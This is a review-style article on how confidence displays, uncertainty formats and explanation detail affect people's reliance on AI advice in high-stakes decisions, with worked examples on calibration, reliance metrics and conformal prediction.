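# Adaptive confidence displays and explanation detail in high-stakes human–AI decisions

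## Joint decisions by a person and an AI, and how they are judged

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system gives advice about a case and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers use it, mostly where a person must remain responsible for the decision. Research on the subject grew out of older work on autopilots and industrial control. Much of it concerns what the screen should show besides the advice. One possibility is a confidence display, which is any number, word, colour, range or set of options that indicates the AI's level of certainty about one piece of advice. Another is an explanation, which gives the reasons for the advice in more or less detail.

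Suppose an emergency doctor is examining a woman with chest pain and shortness of breath. The screen shows "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung), 80%, and a line of reasons: recent surgery, fast pulse, low blood oxygen. The doctor has to decide whether to order a scan or look for something else. A designer could change nearly every part of this screen. The 80% could become the word "likely", an amber bar, a range from 65% to 90%, or a short list of diagnoses that remain possible. The designer could omit the reasons or expand them into a full account with similar past cases. The advice could appear immediately or only after the doctor has entered her own diagnosis. All of this could be the same for every patient and doctor, or it could vary with them. The design affects more than the first diagnosis, because that diagnosis guides later tests and treatment, and one error can lead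 to others.

Hospitals already use broadly similar systems. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, including studies of AI that acts as a second reader of emergency chest radiographs for doctors who are not radiologists, sepsis alerts, and software that speeds the transfer of stroke patients.

### Who goes first

In the AI-first order, the user sees the case and the advice together, then decides. In the human-first order, the user decides alone, sees the advice, and may then revise the decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) call these the concurrent and sequential set-ups in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

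Researchers like the human-first order because it records what the person would have done without help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed; four used the AI-first order, some of which used both. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions contain no independent first step, and that people may anchor on their own first guess and give the advice too little weight. In the AI-first order, people may instead give the advice too much weight, because they have already seen it when they read the case.

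A little evidence from medicine suggests that the arrangement affects results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, covering 52 healthcare studies, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the work to the other. This does not show that it is better for the AI to go first than for the person to, because in a hand-off the person who decided first may not take a second look.

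### Trust, reliance and their failures

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review on which much of the later work builds, define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something else will help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user follows the advice. In their account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, and trust influences the intention to use it, which may or may not lead to use. An operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice without trust, as when a client distrusts a bank's adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. Raees and Papangelis add that users may report high trust in a system simply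 because it tends to agree with them.

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both problems predate modern AI. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a recent case of underreliance, in which Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight.

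Automation bias is a narrower idea than overreliance. It is a person's tendency to defer to a machine's output at the expense of other evidence. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to early studies of computer decision aids, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. Overreliance is an outcome that an experimenter can count, and it can have causes other than automation bias. For example, a doctor without this bias may follow wrong advice about a hard case because she would have made the same mistake alone.

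The goal in most studies is appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition but notes that the literature has not defined the term well. Appropriate reliance is also hard to measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge 100 cases in the human-first order, and each case has two possible answers, such as "scan" and "no scan". The doctor's first answer matches the AI's in 70 cases, and both are right in 60 of those. They disagree in the other 30, where one of them must be right because there are only two answers. Say the AI is right in 20 of these and the doctor in 10. After seeing the advice, the doctor switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong. She keeps her answer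 in the cases where they agreed.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 (she switches) | 8 (she keeps her answer: underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 (she keeps her answer) | 4 (she switches: overreliance) |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 22 |

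The doctor alone gets 60 + 10 = 70 cases right, and the AI alone gets 60 + 20 = 80. Together they get 60 + 12 + 6 = 78. Underreliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and overreliance is 4 out of 10, also 40%. The AI helps the doctor, but the hospital would get two more correct answers by always following the AI.

These rates count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Other studies use different denominators, so the same behaviour produces quite different rates.

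| What the rate divides by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the AI was wrong (for overreliance) or right (for underreliance) | 4/10 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
| All cases in which the AI was wrong or right | 14/20 = 70% | 8/80 = 10% |
| All disagreements | 4/30 = 13% | 8/30 = 27% |

The second row follows what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which they found in 10 of their 22 studies. It also counts the 10 cases where the doctor and the AI made the same mistake, even though the advice changed nothing in those cases. The third row uses the formulas in their appendix. Overreliance rates of 70% in one experiment and 13% in another may differ because they were calculated with different denominators. In the AI-first order, only the second row can be calculated, since nobody knows what the doctor would have answered alone.

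Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the pair of measures that many later experiments have adopted, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) among them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, and gives the share in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, and gives the share in which the person holds firm. In the example:

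RAIR = 12/20 = 0.6

RSR = 6/10 = 0.6

For cases with two options, RAIR is one minus the underreliance rate in the first row, and RSR is one minus the overreliance rate. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the agreements because, when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, no observer can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. A perfect score is 1 on both measures. They regard this as a theoretical limit because some of an AI's errors are random and show no sign that a person could notice.

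### When two are better than one

Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues use this strict test. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the pair do better than the AI alone, which is a looser test when the person is better than the AI. The doctor in the example fails both tests, scoring 78 against the AI's 80.

The pair's score is 60 + (20 × RAIR) + (10 × RSR), which is 78 when both rates are 0.6. To beat the AI's 80, she needs to accept right advice in 15 of the 20 cases instead of 12, or resist wrong advice in 9 of the 10 cases instead of 6. Either change alone would bring the pair to 81. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to make up for the AI's lead. She switches 60% of the time when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. If she had switched equally often but at random, the pair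 would have scored about 75.

Complementarity therefore depends on whether the person can detect signs of the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. Confidence displays and explanations are meant to provide such signs. A confidence score does so only if it correlates with the AI being correct, which depends partly on calibration.

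Accuracy alone can also hide how a new display changes people's reliance on the AI. If a display made the doctor switch to the AI's answer whenever they disagreed, her score would rise from 78 to 80, but her overreliance would rise from 40% to 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a design can improve decisions merely by making people follow the AI more often, without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that people caught more errors. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

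The rates found in these experiments are a limited guide to decisions in a hospital, for two reasons. First, experimenters often deliberately include cases where the advice is wrong, to have enough of them to study. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a classifier that was 86% accurate, and chose the 16 reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half. People may well treat advice differently when it is wrong that often. Second, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants, mostly paid online workers, who had little to lose from a wrong answer.

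### From fixed to adaptive displays

The doctor who improves with AI help but still does worse than the AI is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). In tasks that involved choosing among set options, that shortfall was 0.27. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

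When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the set showed both patterns with the same interface. On fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

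*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's self-updating successor to the 2024 analysis, still finds that people with AI do better on average than people alone (by 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35, from the 171 results that allow the comparison). However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction on the second comparison among studies from 2022–23 alone. In medicine, Strong and colleagues counted favourable findings in 121 of 140 studies, but these mostly compared clinicians with AI to clinicians without it. Only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison also reported how the AI did by itself, so the rest cannot show complementarity.

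Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might focus less on confidence and explanations and more on the division of labour. But their null result could also arise if confidence figures and explanations help in some cases and harm in others. Their analysis compared displays with and without these features, so the benefits and harms could average out to near zero. The results varied widely between experiments, which is consistent with this reading. If it is correct, the choice of what to show, when, and to whom needs improving.

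The designer, the user or the system can make that choice. With a fixed display, the designer makes it once, and an emergency doctor sees a percentage and one line of reasons for every patient. With an adaptable display, the doctor can open a fuller explanation or hide the percentage. An adaptive display changes by itself, according to the case or the user. It might show the fuller explanation only when the AI's confidence is low, or hold back advice from a doctor who has recently accepted all of it. Schemmer and colleagues, in a table of earlier experiments, list one by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which ordinary explanations worsened appropriate reliance and explanations that varied with the AI's confidence improved it.

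With an adaptable display, the user has to recognise when she needs more help, and a doctor who is confidently wrong will see no reason to look for it. An adaptive display removes that burden, but it has to estimate how hard the case is, or how skilled or trusting the doctor is, and this estimate can also be wrong. It is also less predictable, since a doctor cannot be certain that a missing explanation means the same thing today as it did yesterday.

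## What a confidence display tells the user

An adaptive display that opens a fuller explanation whenever the AI's confidence is low works only if the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. The same is true of a fixed percentage that a doctor uses to decide whether to think again. That percentage usually comes from the model itself. A classifier, a program that picks one answer from a set list, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Designers often show the top score as the AI's confidence. But in modern neural networks this score does not automatically match the chance of being right, as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*.

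### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right, so 80% of all cases marked 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of a group of cases, so a single wrong answer marked 80% does not show poor calibration. A calibrated system gets one in five of those cases wrong.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

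ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every bin, and an ECE of 0.15 means confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. The result depends partly on how the evaluator draws the bins. In a very wide bin, overconfidence on some cases can cancel out underconfidence on others.

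Discrimination is how well confidence separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

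Suppose three diagnostic systems each get 80 out of 100 cases right.

| System | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on all 100 cases | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Varied | 95% on 60 cases | 57 | 3 | 0 | 0.78 |
| | 57.5% on 40 cases | 23 | 17 | | |
| Inflated | 99% on 60 cases | 57 | 3 | 0.154 | 0.78 |
| | 90% on 40 cases | 23 | 17 | | |

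The Constant system is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide when to rely on it, because its right and wrong answers carry the same confidence figure. The Varied system is just as accurate and just as well calibrated, but 17 of its 20 errors fall among the 40 cases marked 57.5%, so a doctor who looks again at only those cases will see most of the errors. The Inflated system sorts the cases as well as the Varied system does, but its figures are too high. Its developers could repair it by relabelling 99% as 95% and 90% as 57.5%, once they had compared enough past cases with their outcomes. Relabelling cannot help the Constant system, because every case has the same figure.

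The doctor's gain from the Varied system also depends on how well she does in the doubtful cases. If she follows the AI in the 60 cases marked 95%, she gets 57 of them right. If she decides the other 40 alone and gets 28 right, her total is 85, which is better than the AI's 80. But if those cases are hard for her too and she gets only 22 right, her total is 79, and she would have done better to follow the AI in every case.

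### Better reliance without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found something like this second outcome in an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. To help participants compete with the AI, they also showed next to each fact how many people out of ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more in the human-first order.

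Half the participants also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated. They drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were more common than usual, and the AI's accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% on ordinary cases.

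When participants saw the AI's confidence figure, they adopted its answer more often if confidence was above 80%, whereas without the figure they adopted it about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues call this an improvement in trust calibration, although they measured how often participants switched to the AI's answer, which is reliance rather than trust. The improvement also held when participants had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer.

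However, showing the confidence figure did not make final decisions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and they were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, even the lowest. When the AI's confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that confidence figures may help more when people and the AI make different mistakes. They tried to create this difference by removing marital status from the model and telling participants that they had this extra information, but this had no clear effect. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the extra information may not have helped participants much. Each version of the experiment also had only nine participants, so a small gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

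In a follow-up, nine more people saw, instead of the confidence figure, a bar chart of how each fact contributed to the prediction. They adopted the AI's answer at about the same rate whether or not the model was confident.

A confidence display can also make decisions worse. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people identified objects in blurred photographs with help from one of three classifiers. One classifier was worse than the average person, one was about as good and one was better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded in darker green where confidence was higher. With the best classifier, the shaded display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the worst, it lowered them by 23%, and people changed their first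 answer more often.

The least accurate classifier also had the largest calibration error, so the shading may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy. The shaded display also showed alternative answers that the other display left out, so the two differed in more than confidence.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

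A larger experiment appears to isolate the effect of calibration. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants worked in the human-first order, and the simulated AI's suggestions were labeled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was scripted to be right on exactly half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot had solved about 26%.

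Fregosi and colleagues' main result is that the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated". They used these terms in an unusual way, applying them to each puzzle separately. They called a puzzle calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (8 puzzles), and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (7 puzzles). The AI had medium confidence on the other five.

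By this rule, even a perfectly calibrated system produces many miscalibrated cases. If 95% counts as high and 57.5% as low, the Varied system in the table above has 74 calibrated cases (57 right with high confidence and 17 wrong with low) and 26 miscalibrated ones. Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle from the same AI, so the experiment compares cases where the confidence label pointed towards the right decision with cases where it pointed away from it, rather than a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Its results are therefore evidence about discrimination, on puzzles selected for the purpose.

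Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias with an index that rises as more people abandon a right answer for wrong advice. The index was 0.46 for both miscalibrated puzzles and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated puzzles and low-confidence advice. The figures match because wrong advice is miscalibrated exactly when its confidence is high. A second index, which rises as people reject right advice, was 6.29 for miscalibrated puzzles and 0.54 for calibrated ones.

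So people followed the labels even though the high and low labels pointed the right way on only 8 of 15 puzzles. The size of the gap between 20 points and 2 is harder to interpret. Wrong advice can hardly raise anyone's score, so each group's gain depends on how many of its puzzles came with correct advice. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty or learning may have affected the results.

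### Overconfident and underconfident systems

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared whole AI systems. Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time, and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time in all three versions. Only its confidence differed, averaging 60% in the underconfident version, 70% in the calibrated one and 80% in the overconfident one.

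In the first experiment, 126 people were divided equally among the three versions of the AI. They did ten practice tasks without feedback and then 30 more. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI identified the problem with its confidence. In the second experiment, another 126 people received what Li and colleagues call trust calibration support. Before the practice tasks, a message told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then learned after each practice task whether their answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy.

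| AI's average confidence | Support given | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy from advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |

Without support, overconfidence led people to follow more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more right advice. Both reduced the benefit of having an AI by roughly 40%. The differences between groups are more informative than the overreliance and underreliance rates themselves, which depend on how researchers define them.

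The support helped about three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognise the miscalibration. Those with the overconfident AI then followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. People with the underconfident AI needed to follow its advice more often, but their underreliance did not fall significantly.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a loss of trust that spread from the confidence figures to the AI's answers. People who learned that the figures were wrong had good reason to distrust them, but the answers were as accurate as before. Among people with the overconfident AI, the average trust rating for its predictions was 5.2 without support and 4.4 with it. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack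 of skill. People with the calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback and did not lose trust significantly, so feedback alone does not explain the loss.

The wording of the warning may also have contributed. Its example was an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from an average confidence of 80% would conclude that the AI was right 60% of the time, and would have reason to prefer her own judgement. This cannot explain the underconfident group's results, because that group's example implied that the AI was better than it was. A more useful warning might state the correction directly, for instance "when this system shows 80%, it is right 70% of the time", though the developers could then simply show 70% instead.

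Researchers disagree about whether a display should always show the calibrated figure. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's decisions, because people do not interpret probabilities well. An inflated figure may lead users to follow good advice that they would otherwise give too little weight. But the display also inflates the figure for wrong advice, and a doctor who discovers the practice may stop believing any figure it shows.

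### Percentages, words and ranges

A calibrated percentage helps only if the user reads it as intended. A display can instead give a frequency, such as "8 times out of 10", as Zhang and colleagues did. In an experiment on skin cancer screening, Cao and colleagues found that a frequency format helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately (cited in Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*).

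A display can also express confidence in words. Fregosi and colleagues chose "high", "medium" and "low" because people disagree about percentages: 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. Verbal labels avoid this problem by leaving the cut-offs to the designer. But a doctor who sees "high" doesn't know whether it means 75% or 99%, which she needs to know when a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The exact wording also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

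When the AI predicts a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need, designers often show a range. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true value 95 times out of 100, and a wide interval means an uncertain forecast. Rollwagen and colleagues tested such intervals with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant managers who planned shifts. The screen showed forecasts of care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days. One version showed only a line. Another added a lighter band around the line, with a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A final version also compared the previous month's forecasts with what happened.

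Participants had little trouble using the forecasts to name the days on which the ward needed more or fewer staff. Their average score was between 0.94 and 0.96 in all three versions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones. But when they had to find the days on which the demand forecast was least uncertain, they scored 0.38 with the band and 0.28 with the band and the past forecasts. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. One participant chose a day as the most uncertain because the band peaked there. The explanatory note did not prevent these mistakes.

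The band also made participants less confident in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence was 5.0 with the line alone and 3.9 with the band. Lower confidence would be an improvement if people had been too sure of themselves, but most participants could not read the band correctly, and some who did understand it asked what they should do with the information. One planner suggested scheduling spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was uncertain. A display could include that suggestion, which might be easier to use than a band. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing fixed bands with something users can interact with.

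The study was small, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. They also acknowledge that earlier studies found that people could understand prediction intervals without explanation. Still, these participants knew the work well and misread the display, so professional users may do the same.

### Sets of possible answers

A display can also express uncertainty by listing every plausible answer. A list of five diagnoses indicates more doubt than a list of one. Conformal prediction is a method for building such lists so that they contain the right answer at a rate the designer chooses in advance.

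The method needs a classifier and a set of past cases with known answers that the classifier did not learn from. For each past case, the developer subtracts the classifier's score for the correct answer from 1, so the result is small when that score is high and large when it is low. The developer then chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and sorts the n results from smallest to largest. The threshold is the result at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". For 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th result. For a new patient, the display lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the score is below the threshold.

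If the threshold is 0.85, the display lists every diagnosis with a score above 0.15. When a patient's scores are 0.80 for pulmonary embolism, 0.12 for pneumonia and 0.08 for a heart attack, the doctor sees only "pulmonary embolism". When the scores for the same three diagnoses are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, with 0.10 for a strained muscle, she sees the first three.

The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, which is 90% in this example. This holds even if the classifier's scores are not calibrated. But the new cases must come from the same kind of population as the past ones, so the guarantee may fail if a hospital uses a threshold from another hospital with different patients. The probability is also an average over all patients. If three quarters of patients were straightforward and their lists were right 98% of the time, the lists for the rest could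 be right only 70% of the time and the average would still be above 90%.

In a preregistered experiment, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether these lists help people. Online participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in social media comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the AI's three most likely answers, and others saw a conformal list. The conformal lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, depending on the task. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. Participants with conformal lists were more accurate than those with three answers in all three tasks, but lists did not always make people faster than having no help.

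This is good evidence that varying the length of the list helps. It does not show that a list is better than a percentage, because no group saw the AI's top answer with its confidence. Cresswell and colleagues also left out the scores and the ranking by likelihood, which many real displays would include.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, question whether the guarantee is relevant to what decision-makers want. If a list contains both pulmonary embolism and a strained muscle, the doctor's decision to order a scan depends on how likely an embolism is and how dangerous it would be to miss one. A 20% chance of embolism may call for a different action than a 75% chance, but the list can look the same in both cases. Calibrated probabilities for each diagnosis would show her the difference. The list may still suit a doctor who wants a reminder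 of what she has not yet ruled out.

### Confidence that changes during a task

The displays described so far show confidence once per decision. In an aircraft or an intensive care unit, the situation may change while the user is acting on the advice. Aviation researchers studied this problem with pilots facing ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall (a sudden loss of lift).

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment with 27 pilots. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a display that described the icing condition, and nine had a display of commands for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave commands.

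McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether confidence information could reduce this kind of harm. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, helped by a neural network that detected icing and advised on how to respond. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

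These pilots performed better with confidence information, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants did not. Two differences may explain this. The pilots were experts who could see and feel how the aircraft responded, which could expose an error in the advice. They could also change course after their first decision, and a fall in the system's confidence might prompt them to reconsider. Participants in the income task had neither advantage. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a doctor who is treating a patient and watching the results is in some respects more like the pilots than like the participants in the income task.

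### Confidence in each part of an answer

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise a further problem because they give advice as text, and one answer can contain several claims. A model might be right about the usual symptoms of an infection and wrong about how long it takes to develop. A single confidence figure for the whole answer does not show a doctor which claim to check.

Villavicencio and colleagues compared displays with different levels of detail. They recruited 192 people without medical jobs and gave them eight difficult medical questions with answers written in advance by the language model GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one bar for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a number for each step in the reasoning, and a fourth saw red shading on words where the model's confidence was lower. Everyone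 could follow links in the answer or search the web.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences, but the displays changed how people reached their answers. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty information (73% against 67%). Those who saw a figure for each reasoning step did not agree with the model more often, but they checked less. They had an estimated 32% chance of clicking on a link, against 56% for those without uncertainty information, and a 25% chance of searching the web, against 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers.

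Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have allowed people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would save time if the figures were reliable, but it is risky with a model that is wrong half the time. The diagram also set out the argument for the answer, and longer explanations can make an answer more believable. The displays also looked very different, and their figures came from different sources. The experiment therefore cannot show that the level of detail alone caused the difference. The shading used the probability the model gave to each word, while the bar and the diagram used figures the model produced when asked how uncertain it was. A word can have a low probability simply because another word would have done just as well, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

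The confidence figures that language models give for their answers are still not reliable enough for a doctor to take at face value. Villavicencio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these figures are often too high, even when the answer is wrong. Prompting a model to reason step by step can make them more faithful. Developers can also generate several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree, but the answers may agree because the model repeats the same mistake. This experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how well the newest models judge their own answers.

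A hospital can check a model's confidence figures on its own cases. If the model is right in 90 of 100 cases that it marked 90%, the true rate is probably within about 6 percentage points of 90%. With 20 cases, the margin is about 13 points. The hospital would need to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model. It would also need to look at where the errors fall, because a model that marked every answer 90% could pass the check without helping doctors find mistakes.

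## How much explanation to give

A reliable confidence figure can help a doctor decide which cases deserve a second look, but it doesn't show what to look at, which an explanation might. Designers can add detail to an explanation in several ways that affect the reader differently, though they often treat detail as a single quantity.

### What counts as detail

Here are four levels of detail the screen could use to explain the advice to scan the woman with chest pain for a pulmonary embolism. The figures are invented.

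| Level | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| None | Pulmonary embolism, 80%. Order a CT scan. |
| One line | The same advice, plus: recent surgery, fast pulse, low blood oxygen. |
| Main factors | The same advice, plus: hip surgery 9 days ago (strong effect); pulse 118 (moderate effect); blood oxygen 89% (moderate effect); no fever, which makes pneumonia less likely (slight effect). |
| Full account | The main factors, plus: no leg swelling and no earlier clots, which count against an embolism; 50 similar past patients, of whom 40 had one; a note that the system is less accurate in pregnancy; links to the test results. |

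Each level is longer than the last, but the levels also differ in what researchers call scope. The pulse and oxygen reading are a local explanation because they concern this patient, while the note about pregnancy is a global explanation because it concerns the whole model. The full account also differs in direction, because it includes a counter-explanation, which gives reasons why the AI's advice might be wrong.

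Explanations of the same length can differ in how abstract they are. The screen could show "blood oxygen 89%", "low blood oxygen" or "signs of a blocked lung artery". The doctor can check the number against the monitor. The last phrase does little more than repeat the diagnosis. Finally, the system can show these details automatically or only when the doctor asks.

An experiment that compares a one-line explanation with a full account changes several things at once. If doctors decide better with the full account, the cause could be its length, the findings against the diagnosis or the links to the test results.

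### The cost of checking

The best-known theory of when explanations help comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Using a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics, Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the benefit of engaging with a case against the effort it would take. People who engage can solve the case alone or verify the AI's answer, perhaps using the explanation, while those who don't engage accept the answer. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging easier, and many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not do this. Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the advice.

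Finding a way through a maze, for example, may take minutes, but tracing a route that the AI has drawn takes seconds, and a route that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. In the income task, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues' bar chart gave participants nothing they could check, because nobody can tell from a person's occupation whether she earns more than $50,000.

A rough inequality expresses the argument. Checking is worth the effort when:

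chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check exposes the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. In the Varied system described earlier, 5% of the answers marked 95% are wrong, so a doctor who checked all of them would spend 80 minutes per error caught, compared with about nine minutes for the answers marked 57.5%.

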